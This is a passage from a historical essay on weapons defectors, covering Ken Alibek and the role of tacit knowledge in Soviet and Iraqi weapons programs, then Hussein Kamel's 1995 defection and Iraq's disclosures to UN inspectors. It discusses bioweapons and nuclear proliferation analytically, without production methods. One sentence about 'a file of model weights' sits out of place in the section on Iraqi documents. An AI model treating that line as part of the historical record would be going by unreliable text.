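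Patrick had a standard of comparison that the officials lacked. When Alibek told him how much the Soviet plants could produce, Patrick put his head down on the table. He later said that one plant could have made 300 times as much as the Americans had. An intelligence officer could have recorded the number correctly without knowing whether it was unusually high. A specialist can also check whether claims about a process are consistent with each other, which tests whether a story is plausible but doesn't prove it. Patrick's own experience of making weapons was more than twenty years old and predated genetic engineering, so he was a weaker judge of Alibek's claims about it.

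An expert can also ask about things the witness would never think to mention. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries for an oral history. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that people with practical skills often don't know they have them. They do something a certain way, it works, and they leave it out of the written instructions.

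In her own interviews, the answers depended heavily on how she asked the question. She asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course they could. She then asked him to describe the work from beginning to end. At each stage he remembered something else the group would have to know and another specialist it would have to recruit. In the end he conceded that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. Alibek's claim in his memoir that biological weapons are "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use" resembles the Russian veteran's first answer.

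### What one expert is worth to a recipient

Patrick and Alibek gave very different estimates of how much a Soviet weapons scientist could help another country. Patrick told NOVA that such people could significantly improve Iraq's program "overnight". Alibek estimated in his memoir that one of them could save a country "months, perhaps years" of research. Research on tacit knowledge mostly supports Alibek's estimate, and it suggests that how much a scientist helps depends heavily on who is already working for the recipient.

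The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store and pass on in documents or computer files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They asked whether published physics would be enough to build a bomb, and their first evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 the physicists had the basic idea of the weapon and much of the theory. The first plan for the laboratory called for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000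 technical staff. Some were purifying plutonium, which the plan had not foreseen, but many were solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

Their second body of evidence was interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer simulations had not replaced human judgement, because it took experience to decide whether a simulation was good enough to trust. Dennis drew on this research in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, and reported that a laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. The United States had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

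They also looked at countries that tried to copy a bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* says the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country had been ruined by war and had to build a plutonium industry before it could test anything.

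The Livermore laboratory in California avoids that difficulty. The US government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, with ample money and full access to what Los Alamos had written down. Dennis describes its first two tests as fizzles. One left the test tower standing. The newcomers' deliberate use of unfamiliar designs and materials could also explain the failures, though an experienced team might have known which ones to avoid.

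Practice matters even more in biology, because living organisms are less predictable than metal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that Vector, the Siberian institute at Koltsovo, recruited leading virologists in the 1970s, and that they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with specialists from another Soviet facility training them. Veterans of the American program told her that they had started from nothing and needed about two decades. Skill with one organism also transferred poorly to another, so groups that failed with one and switched often had to start again.

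She concludes that the necessary skills are held by teams. Nobody she interviewed could have done every stage alone. Her book on the subject draws on research on business organisations, which *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) explains in a set of reviews. According to that research, an organisation's knowledge lies partly in who works with whom, on which tasks and with which tools. A person who moves abroad leaves the rest of that network behind. Written procedures are also incomplete, because laboratories adapt them and rarely record the changes.

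Kathleen Vogel reached a compatible conclusion in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which studied one former production facility in Kazakhstan, the republic where Alibek had commanded Stepnogorsk. She argues that a militarily useful weapon depends on the cumulative experience of the people who worked at the facility, as well as on money, recipes, equipment and buildings.

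Management can waste that experience. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that work organisation and leadership constrained small programs, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as well as large ones. Secrecy makes this worse because it stops colleagues from learning from each other. The Arms Control Association's review of her book of the same title says she contrasts the American program, where staff shared knowledge, with the Soviet one, which kept it in sealed compartments. Eden and colleagues cite her finding that Soviet staff sometimes faked results to meet the plan.

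Two cautions apply to this evidence. First, Aum had money and trained scientists and still failed, but it lacked more than skill. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) notes that it never obtained a virulent strain. Second, the Soviet program, for all its faults, made large quantities of agents. Eden and colleagues give a figure of hundreds of tons of anthrax, which comes from a 1998 newspaper report of a defector's warnings. The estimate of how well a badly run program could do therefore rests partly on Alibek's own word.

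So a lone expert helps most in a country that already has a working team. In the 1930s, laboratories often failed to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the published papers. Dennis describes how Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, solved the problem by hiring one graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented the cyclotron. Tuve already had a laboratory and skilled colleagues, and lacked only someone who had built one before. A group without these would get much less from the same person, but it would still learn that the work can be done and roughly how hard it is, which MacKenzie and Spinardi count as useful information in itself.

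Alibek's rank also affected the value of his know-how. As first deputy chief of a compartmented program, he was one of the few people who could see how its parts fitted together. But he had left the plant for an office in 1987, and he relied on subordinates for the details of many projects. He could have told a foreign program whom to hire and which projects had disappointed, but he could not have replaced the people who did the daily work.

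Foreign governments seem to have wanted his help anyway. In 1995 a man who said he represented South Korea offered him a lot of money to come to Seoul and advise on defence against North Korean weapons. A French embassy official and a friend with Israeli connections also approached him. All three asked for help with defence, but Alibek writes that the same knowledge is the key to offensive weapons. He referred the Korean to official channels and asked the embassy for a formal letter, and heard nothing more from either.

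### Whether new tools make experience unnecessary

Much tacit knowledge eventually ends up inside machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a piece of DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the technique into equipment that any laboratory can buy, and users now need only learn to operate it. Particle accelerators are also available off the shelf, so nobody needs to recruit a Berkeley graduate. On this view, the studies of Livermore and Vector describe how hard the work used to be.

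Eden and colleagues raise the question about Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which came out just as CRISPR, a far easier way to edit genes, was spreading through biology. They do not settle it, but they propose asking what skills, management and equipment each new tool still requires, and how often it fails for ordinary users.

That is the right way to test the objection, because a tool usually replaces skill at only one step. Iraq had bought much of its nuclear equipment abroad, but Mackenzie and Spinardi report that its engineers still needed time to learn to operate it. By the Gulf War, the engineers had not solved the problems of producing the material or designing the weapon. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept, though, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a program but makes it slower, more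 expensive and more likely to fail early on. If tools keep replacing routine skills, that delay should shrink, and an expert like Alibek would be useful mainly for judging what to attempt.

### From a secret debriefing to a public career

The United States was not building biological weapons, so it wanted Alibek's know-how only to understand the Soviet program and defend against it. It wanted to do this quietly at first, and did not announce his arrival. Press reports in 1993 and 1994 mentioned a second biological defector without naming him. The formal debriefing ended in late 1993, and officials advised him not to speak too bluntly about Russia. One told him that there might well be questionable activities there, but that diplomacy required silence for the moment.

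Next, an Alabama company with intelligence contracts commissioned Alibek to write a secret history of the Soviet program, according to the Los Angeles Times. The memoir describes a joint history with Patrick, probably part of the same work, that compared the two countries' programs from 1945 to 1969. They found that both sides had experimented with the same agents, sometimes less than a year apart, a pattern neither man could have seen from his own side's records. Patrick came to agree with Alibek that there had probably been a Soviet spy in the American laboratories. A former Soviet intelligence general had also written in his memoirs that American secrets on the subject reached Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s. However, two countries working on the same problem might have made similar choices independently.

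Alibek became a public figure in 1998, when he appeared on network television in February and testified to Congress in May. His book *Biohazard* followed in 1999. Vaughn Forrest, a congressional aide with CIA contacts from the Afghan war, arranged the hearing and introduced him to influential legislators. Alibek also privately briefed the second-highest-ranking US military officer.

In August 1998 Alibek met a former colleague, by then director of a Biopreparat institute, in a hotel bar near Washington. The colleague told him Kalinin was saying that Alibek would never leave Russia alive if he came back. Another Russian official told an American guest that he had named his two pet monkeys Pasechnik and Alibekov, and that he beat one or the other when he was in a bad mood.

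Alibek's effect on American policy is hard to measure. Thomas Monath, who led a group that advised the CIA on biological attack, told the Los Angeles Times that Alibek had driven the concern about smallpox in particular. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefence adviser to President George W. Bush, called his effect "substantial and profound". Part of that effect came from disputed claims about Iraq and engineered viruses. But the sharpest rise in spending followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. According to the foreword to Leitenberg, the federal government appropriated almost $30 billion within four years, with virtually no threat analysis beforehand. Alibek had already given a frightening and detailed account of the danger, which probably made the money easier to justify.

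By his own count, he also won about $28 million of it in federal grants and contracts, for himself or for organisations that employed him. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave one of his companies a $3.59 million contract in July 2001. Alibek wanted a treatment that would protect against many diseases at once, since an attacker could choose among dozens. The aim was reasonable, but DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, complained that mixing several drugs made it hard to tell which of them was working. Tether had resisted paying for more, and in March 2004 Representative James Saxton rebuked him at a hearing and told him to be "more on his side". DARPA kept funding him, though Tether said he first made Alibek agree to experiments that DARPA's staff had designed.

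Saxton had introduced Alibek to the legislators who could direct money to his projects. Saxton's former chief of staff lobbied for Alibek's company, and Forrest became one of its directors. Saxton said he acted only for national security. Alibek had few other ways to earn a living from what he knew, and the government itself had offered him consulting work to persuade him to come. Still, the arrangement was bad for anyone who wanted his candid opinion, because his income now depended on the size of the threat he described.

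### Clear Vision and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, The New York Times reported that American agencies had been reproducing parts of the Soviet program to defend against them. In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small munition for spreading germs, because it feared that someone was selling the design. The Pentagon planned to make an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. That plan became known as Project Jefferson.

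Project Jefferson did not need a defector to supply the information. The Russian scientists at Obolensk had described the strain in the British journal *Vaccine* in 1997, as Alibek and Handelman themselves point out. A defector could at most have explained how the paper related to older weapons work.

Clear Vision is a harder case, because the bomblet was a secret Soviet design. Alibek had supervised open-air weapons tests and could have described what he saw. In 1997 he also worked for Battelle, the research organisation that later tested the model for the CIA. But that does not show that he contributed to the project, and the Americans could have learned about the bomblet in other ways. It has not been established whether any defector helped.

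The dispute over the projects' legality is about the two halves of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The first allows members to hold types and quantities of germs that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. Jefferson fits fairly well within that rule, since a small amount of the strain would be enough to test a vaccine. The second half bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and has no similar exception for defence. Officials argued that a model bomblet built to study a threat has no hostile purpose, and that this one lacked parts a working bomb would need. Critics, including some former officials, answered that a bomblet is a weapon whatever its builder intends, and that Washington would not have accepted the same excuse from Moscow.

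The critics have the better argument on Clear Vision. Soviet officials had also called their secret work defensive, and outsiders cannot verify intentions. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make about their defensive research, which made its explanation harder to check. Leitenberg raised the same worry about the much larger research program after 2001, and found that neither the individual departments nor the government as a whole was overseeing it adequately.

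### Later years

Alibek joined George Mason University in 2001 and helped lead its biodefence centre. In 2003 the university announced that his research suggested smallpox vaccination might increase immunity to HIV, although two leading medical journals had rejected the work. He also lent his name to pills that an internet seller promoted as support for the immune system. He resigned on 31 August 2006. By his account, the university had asked him to close or leave his company, and he chose to stay with the company. In 2007 he was raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine that would sell to the American emergency stockpile.

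In about 2010 he moved to Kazakhstan, whose defence ministry had offered him a general's rank eighteen years earlier. He taught and did medical research at Nazarbayev University in the capital. He later returned to the United States and worked for Locus, an Ohio company that uses fermentation to make industrial and agricultural products.

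## Records and the fear of disclosure: Hussein Kamel, 1995

Hussein Kamel's defection gave foreigners far more records than Pasechnik's or Alibekov's, although he seems to have carried none of them out of Iraq. The Iraqi government did not know what he would tell UN inspectors, so within two weeks of his arrival in Jordan it had led them to more than half a million pages on its secret weapons programs.

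### What Iraq still denied in July 1995

By the summer of 1995 UNSCOM had been inspecting Iraq for four years and seemed close to finishing its work on chemical weapons and missiles. In June its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, reported to the Security Council that Iraq had done most of what the ceasefire required in both fields. UNSCOM revised that assessment in its October 1995 United Nations report, which describes what Iraq had been hiding in both. Iraq had declared that it made the nerve agent VX only in laboratory quantities, between April 1987 and September 1988, and gave up because the product was poor and unstable. It denied testing missiles with chemical warheads. It also claimed that it had destroyed all its documents on the programs in 1991. UNSCOM had never believed this, because it was hard to imagine a government destroying every record of work that had cost billions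 of dollars.

The open dispute was over biological weapons. In March 1995 Iraq formally repeated its claim that it had only ever had a small defensive research program with ten staff. But UNSCOM's scientists had found that Iraq could not account for large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. In April they reported a high risk that Iraq had bought such items for banned work and had already used some of them, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war.

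Iraq conceded part of this on 1 July. Its officials told Ekeus that Iraq had run an offensive program from 1986 to 1990 and had made large quantities of two agents at a site called Al Hakam, but they denied putting either agent into weapons. Iraq repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August, even though UNSCOM's experts had strongly advised it not to submit a deficient document.

Iraq was also threatening to end all cooperation. Saddam Hussein announced on 17 July that it would do so unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister then set a deadline of 31 August. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, repeated the threat to Ekeus in Baghdad on 5 August. When Ekeus got back to New York on 7 August, he found a message from Aziz insisting that the deadline was serious, and Kamel left Baghdad that evening.

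### The flight and the farm

Kamel was Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law. The month after he left, he told Fischer, a correspondent for Time magazine, that he had travelled in an official motorcade because he had told people he was going to a conference in Bulgaria by way of Amman. He said the Iraqi border guards never asked for his passport. His brother, who had married another of Saddam's daughters, came too, with both men's wives and children. They reached Amman at half past three in the morning and hired a taxi to lead them to a hotel, because Kamel had always relied on Jordanian officials to show him around.

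Kamel told Fischer that he left for the good of the country and complained that Iraq executed too many people. This is hard to take at face value, because he acknowledged in the same interview that he had been in charge of the Republican Guard, units of which crushed the 1991 uprisings. The Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.* also cites family infighting as a reason, especially with Saddam's violent eldest son, Uday. People who knew Kamel told the paper that he wanted to rule Iraq himself.

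Baghdad reversed its policy within a week. On 13 August the oil minister, Amer Rashid, wrote to invite Ekeus back. He claimed the government had discovered that Kamel had ordered technicians to withhold information from the inspectors and even from Aziz. The next day Aziz dropped the deadline. Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times that while he was packing for Jordan, Aziz had telephoned, sounding "almost hysterical", and begged him to come to Baghdad first.

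Ekeus arrived on 17 August with the head of the IAEA's inspection team. That evening, Iraqi officials withdrew the declaration they had given him thirteen days earlier. They now said Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War.

On 20 August, as he was about to leave, Ekeus complained in public that he had not received a single document to help him verify any of this. Amer Rashid soon contacted him and suggested that he stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found wooden and metal boxes full of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, along with some banned components.

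Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times that he "didn't believe that story at all". Former Iraqi officials later gave American investigators a more convincing one. They said the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president, had kept many of the papers in houses around Baghdad. After Kamel fled, Saddam's younger son Qusay asked a colonel where they were. The colonel's men drove the papers to a different farm and burned about a quarter of them over nearly two days. Then someone thought of using the rest to incriminate Kamel, and a convoy delivered them to his farm during the night. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

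The accusation was false about the farm, but Kamel did have a part in hiding the papers. According to the same investigators, he had ordered the directors of the weapons sites in 1991 to gather their technical papers and give them to the security services. Qusay worked with him on the concealment, so it was never a secret from the ruling family. Baghdad kept to its version anyway. In his 1998 statement *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, Al-Saadi, then an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, still maintained that the government had learned of the hidden papers only because Kamel defected.

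### What the papers and admissions changed

Iraq's account changed in every field, as the table shows.

| Field | What Iraq had declared by early August 1995 | What inspectors had learned by October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | It produced two agents in quantity and put none into weapons | It made more agents at more sites, and in January 1991 it deployed filled bombs and missile warheads at four locations |
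| Chemical | It made VX in a laboratory in 1987 and 1988 | It worked on VX from May 1985 to December 1990 and produced it on an industrial scale |
| Missiles | It destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 and never tested a chemical warhead | It destroyed 83, built its own engines and flew three tests with chemical warheads |
| Nuclear | It developed its centrifuges at the Tuwaitha research centre | It began a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding |

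The figures in the biological row come almost entirely from Iraq's own statements. Iraq now declared that it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mould. UNSCOM stressed that it could not vouch for these figures. Iraqi officials also said they had destroyed the weapons in 1991 on a spoken order, but nobody could remember its date. They showed inspectors a place where they said they had destroyed the warheads, then changed their story about it.

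The chemical findings had better support, because UNSCOM's chemists found evidence in the farm papers and then confronted Iraqi officials with it. Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had made enough of one ingredient for about 90 tonnes of VX. UNSCOM found no conclusive proof that Iraq had disposed of all its ingredients, so it could not rule out that some VX still existed.

The six-missile discrepancy did lasting damage to Iraq's credibility. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the number of missiles it destroyed to hide its tests and engine production. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt every other claim that Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons, including any that were true.

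Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program. Iraqi officials had previously made excuses for not having them, two of which appear in an IAEA report that the United Nations (1995) circulated in October. One was that the invasion of Kuwait had virtually halted the atomic energy commission's work. The other was that the centrifuge project belonged to a separate organisation, which would have handled its own files. By December the IAEA had taken almost a million pages on the nuclear program to Vienna, including those that Iraq gave it directly, according to a letter the United Nations published that month. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes the collection a year after the find. It included a nearly complete set of the program's 1,572 technical reports and many drawings of centrifuges, the machines that Iraq was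 developing to enrich uranium. Inspectors had only just finished a first look through some 50,000 microfiche cards from the farm. Iraq had since supplied about nine kilometres of microfilm, and inspectors had begun sorting the first batch. A file of model weights is useful as soon as someone can run it, without the years of reading that truckloads of paper require.

Despite its size, the collection had large gaps. It contained nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Corporation, which Kamel had run, or from the defence ministry's archives. Barton Gellman, who covered the inspections for The Washington Post, said in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that the biological papers described only research, with nothing about loading agents into weapons. He thought Iraq had withheld the most important material in each field.

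That is plausible, but the way Iraq selected the papers in 1991 also explains some of the gaps. Site directors had orders to save "important documents", which they took to mean documents about how to make things. Iraq was saving instructions for a future program, and a weapons engineer would not need records such as the production totals, suppliers' names and destruction orders that the inspectors wanted as evidence about the old program.

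Some of the papers also needed checking. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* discusses a one-page Iraqi intelligence memo from the farm, dated 6 October 1990, about an apparent offer of bomb designs from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. More than eight years after the find, investigators still had questions about the memo's authenticity.

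### Why Baghdad disclosed before he spoke

Iraq made its biggest admissions before Kamel had met the inspectors. Its officials described the biological weapons on 17 August and produced the boxes on 20 August. Ekeus interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August. Iraq was reacting to what Kamel might say, because it could not find out what he had already said.

Until then, Iraqi officials had mostly admitted things only when UNSCOM already had evidence of them, a pattern the October report criticizes in the missile field. This approach depended on knowing what UNSCOM knew, which Iraq may have learned from Ekeus's Arabic translator. Barry's early 2003 Newsweek article, *The Defector's Secrets*, reported Kamel's claim that the translator was an Iraqi agent who had been reporting to Kamel.

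Kamel's departure made the approach useless. If one of his engineers had fled, Baghdad could have admitted only the projects that engineer had worked on. But Kamel had supervised everything, so officials had to assume that the inspectors might soon learn any of it. Being caught in another lie would hurt their case for ending sanctions. By confessing first, they could present the facts in their own way and blame Kamel for the delay.

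Barry's sources said the inspectors kept part of Kamel's account secret because Saddam did not know how much Kamel had revealed, and they hoped to bluff him into disclosing more. Iraq made further admissions in September, about VX and about missile designs with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometres.

Kamel expected this to be temporary. He told Ekeus that Baghdad would return to its old policies if he stopped making public statements for three weeks. It took longer than that, and the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, dates the return to deception to January and February 1996, when Kamel was still in Amman but had few visitors. By then inspectors had been questioning Iraqi officials for months, and the officials could probably work out from the questions much of what Kamel had and had not disclosed.

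### The interview of 22 August

UNSCOM's fifteen-page *Note for the File* records the interview, which began at 7:50 p.m. and lasted about three hours. Ekeus brought Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile specialist who took the notes. A member of the Jordanian king's court interpreted.

Much of what Kamel said only confirmed what his visitors already knew, and they often supplied the answer in the question. Ekeus asked whether there had been 25 biological missile warheads, a number Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. Iraq had also described its centrifuge project in detail but insisted that the work took place at Tuwaitha. Kamel placed it at "Al Salih" and agreed when Zifferero asked whether he meant Rashdiya, a site near Baghdad. He added that it was the main centre and that officials had named Tuwaitha "to divert attention". When Zifferero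 kept asking why Iraq would admit to the project and hide the building, Kamel could only say that hiding sites was the policy.

Kamel was more useful on where the records were. He said that the nuclear blueprints still existed on microfiche and that blueprints for the long-range missiles were "in a safe place". The Special Guards had hidden computer disks of nuclear data in the same place as two Scud missile launchers. He did not know the location, but he named two men who did, one of them Qusay. He also said that employees of the Military Industrialization Corporation had been told to take documents home, and predicted "a new war of searches". Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers after destroying all the missiles. Kamel answered that keeping them was the first step towards producing missiles again.

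He was just as definite that the weapons themselves were gone. He said that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons and that there was "not a single missile left". Near the end he added that he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed, and that all weapons of every type, including nuclear weapons and missiles, were gone.

Some of his other answers were wrong or confused. He said the biological weapons had been destroyed after the inspectors arrived, then a moment later said they had been destroyed before. He said Iraq ended its VX program after the war with Iran ended in 1988, and he could remember at most "minimal" chemical production after that. UNSCOM soon concluded from the papers that the VX work had continued until December 1990. He also rejected Baghdad's account of the 1990 crash program, though he agreed that Iraq had decided to use the French reactor fuel.

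Barry partly explains this by noting that Kamel was a manager, not a scientist, and that some of his technical claims proved faulty. But Kamel said he had ordered the destruction himself, and a manager would remember that better than the history of a chemical process. A military aide who defected with him, and whom Barry's sources considered more reliable on technical matters, confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the stocks. Kamel also wanted the inspectors' governments to help bring down Saddam, and claiming that Iraq still had hidden weapons would have served that goal better.

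At the end, Kamel complained of "three jokes" that Baghdad was telling about him: that he was responsible for the concealment, that he worked for the CIA, and that the documents had been hidden at his farm. The American investigators found that he was right to dismiss the farm story, but the first "joke" had some truth in it. He also called Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, "a professional liar". During the evening he had sent for a Major Ezzeddin, who said that two moulds for making missiles had been on his own farm until 1992. So Iraq had used private farms as hiding places, which may be why somebody thought the chicken house would be believable.

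### What Iraqi intelligence thought it had lost

A group of Iraqi intelligence officers called the Intentions Committee met on 28 August, a week after the interview, to assess the defection. The Iraqi Intelligence Service's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995) sets out their views and barely mentions weapons secrets. The officers believed that King Hussein of Jordan had persuaded Kamel that he could replace Saddam, and had arranged the timing of his escape with the Americans. They listed American troop movements and military exercises as signs that Washington meant to exploit the defection. The only secret they thought Kamel had given away was an Iraqi plan to attack Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

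They also searched his past behaviour for signs of treason. They accused him of surrounding himself with officials personally loyal to him, and of worsening inflation with wasteful projects such as two-level bridges. They noted that he had always been wary of the intelligence service.

Baghdad did care about the weapons information. Aziz and Amer Rashid had been dealing with it for two weeks, and the committee's subject was American intentions. But the report shows that part of the government saw Kamel mainly as a possible ruler. The officers thought Washington overestimated his political strength inside Iraq. They were right that he had little, although Washington never backed him.

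### What inspectors would have found without him

UNSCOM had uncovered the biological program before Kamel left. Its *Chronology of Main Events* credits UNSCOM's investigations and "irrefutable evidence" for Iraq's admission of 1 July. UNSCOM has an interest in claiming the credit, but the dates support the claim. In July its experts also suspected that Iraq was hiding actual weapons, because the gaps in the draft declaration all fell where evidence of weapons or military involvement would have been. They would probably have kept investigating the program and pressing Iraq even if Kamel had stayed.

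The other fields were less promising. In June UNSCOM had told the Security Council that chemical weapons and missiles were largely dealt with. It did not know the scale of the VX program or that Iraq was making missile engines. It still had unanswered questions in both fields and the right to pursue them, but sanctions were unpopular and some governments were losing patience. Robin Wright, a Los Angeles Times journalist, told Frontline that many inspectors thought Iraq had turned over most of its weapons and were ready to say so. She thought the whole crisis might have ended there. Richard Haass, a foreign policy scholar, recalled people saying that the inspectors were "looking in dry holes".

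In a United Nations report of December 1995, UNSCOM judged that the same work would have taken considerable time without Iraq's admissions. It also thought a very serious crisis would have followed if Iraq had not withdrawn its ultimatum. In another document, from January 1999, it divided all its disarmament work into the periods before and after Kamel's departure.

Had Kamel stayed, the inspectors would probably have established the biological program but missed much of the rest, at least for some years. Their gains in August 1995 came more from his departure than from his testimony. But four years of earlier inspections had taught UNSCOM enough to recognise what was missing from the boxes and to refuse Iraq's next set of declarations. Without that work, Iraq might have been able to admit much less.

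### Quoting the defection and leaving out the destruction

American officials cited Kamel as proof of Iraqi deception long before the 2003 war, and did so more often as it approached. The American media watchdog FAIR collected the main examples. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that "we often learned more as the result of defections" than from inspections. On 7 October President George W. Bush told the country that after Kamel defected, Iraq had to admit producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. He called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq did not admit making four tons of VX until after Kamel defected.

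These statements about the past were largely accurate. Bush's total, for example, matches what Iraq declared in August 1995. But a listener would assume Kamel had said the weapons still existed, when he had said that Iraq destroyed them. His testimony was strong evidence that Iraq had concealed its programs, but it was also evidence against the claim that Iraq still had stockpiles, and the officials left that part out. FAIR counted four articles on the opinion pages of The New York Times in four months that also cited Kamel in support of claims about Iraq's weapons without mentioning the destruction. FAIR mistakenly wrote that he had left Iraq with crates of secret documents.

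Newsweek published Barry's article in late February 2003, in its issue dated 3 March. Barry had obtained the UN note, and reported that Kamel had told the same story to the CIA and to MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* quotes CIA spokesman Bill Harlow's reply the same day: "It is incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue." Two days later Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge academic, posted the complete note online. The note proved only what Kamel had told the UN, not the CIA.

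Ekeus then called Kamel, his own witness, "a consummate liar" and said the claim was absurd because UNSCOM itself had destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons between 1992 and 1994. Scott Ritter, who had led UNSCOM's inquiry into the defection, replied that Ekeus was confusing two sets of weapons. UNSCOM destroyed the weapons Iraq had declared, while Kamel meant the undeclared ones, which Iraq destroyed secretly in 1991. Ritter's explanation is convincing, since Kamel headed the weapons industries when Iraq handed over the declared weapons and must have known about them.

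Ekeus also had better arguments. According to *Iraq's most senior defector*, a BBC report by Gilligan, he said that Iraq never proved it had destroyed many of its biological weapons and that growth medium was still missing. Nicholas Soames, a former British defence minister, told Gilligan that British intelligence had thought Kamel unreliable. Dan Plesch, a defence analyst, asked why Britain and America had then relied on him when it suited them. A government may believe one part of a witness's account and doubt another, but it should then tell the public about both. Tim Dowse, who later ran Britain's intelligence assessments staff, told the Iraq Inquiry there was some doubt whether Kamel was in a position to know about the chemical weapons, a doubt officials could have disclosed in 2002.

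The Nation's *Meet the Prime WMD Fabricator* blamed Ekeus for keeping Kamel's claim secret while sanctions went on killing Iraqi children. Ekeus had a good reason in August 1995, because the bluff was producing results and no documents supported Kamel. Iraq had already said publicly that it had destroyed the weapons, so Ekeus was concealing only that its most senior defector agreed. But once Kamel was dead and Iraq had gone back to obstruction, the bluff could achieve little, and there was little apparent reason to keep his claim from the Security Council.

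After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons, but it found no stockpiles. David Kay, the group's principal adviser, admitted that everyone had expected the job "to be easier than it has turned out to be". Kenneth Pollack, who quotes him in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, had himself cited Kamel in a New York Times article calling for war. The group concluded that Saddam wanted to preserve the "intellectual capital" for weapons while getting the sanctions lifted (CIA, *Regime Strategic Intent*, 2004). This is close to what Kamel had described in Amman, where he said the weapons were gone but the blueprints had been kept. Former officials told the group that Saddam had also wanted his scientists to keep their knowledge in their heads, where inspectors could not find it.

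A CIA paper from January 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) eventually got released, reviewed how the agency had gone wrong. According to Time's summary of the argument, Iraq decided after the defection that large-scale deception was no longer workable and moved towards disclosure, but analysts were unwilling to accept anything Iraq said because of its record of cheating. Dowse similarly told the British inquiry that Kamel's exposure of a deception campaign run from the top "very much coloured our approach thereafter".

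### Amman, and the return to Baghdad

King Hussein gave Kamel asylum and a palace, and allowed American, British and UN officials to question him there. Exiles and Western governments at first promoted him as a possible successor to Saddam, but their support soon faded. Iraqi exiles distrusted a man who had served the regime for so long. *A defector who never was!!!* (Vivekanand, 2003), an account by a journalist in Amman, describes how his hosts moved him to a smaller palace. The visits stopped and journalists no longer called. Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times that Kamel was "a man without a future". Barry reported that after six months Kamel realised the United States would not help him become Iraq's ruler.

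Then Saddam sent word that he would forgive everything if Kamel brought the family home. Kamel had told Fischer in September that Baghdad would spend its entire budget on eliminating him. But Ekeus thought Kamel expected only a beating, because he was the father of Saddam's grandchildren.

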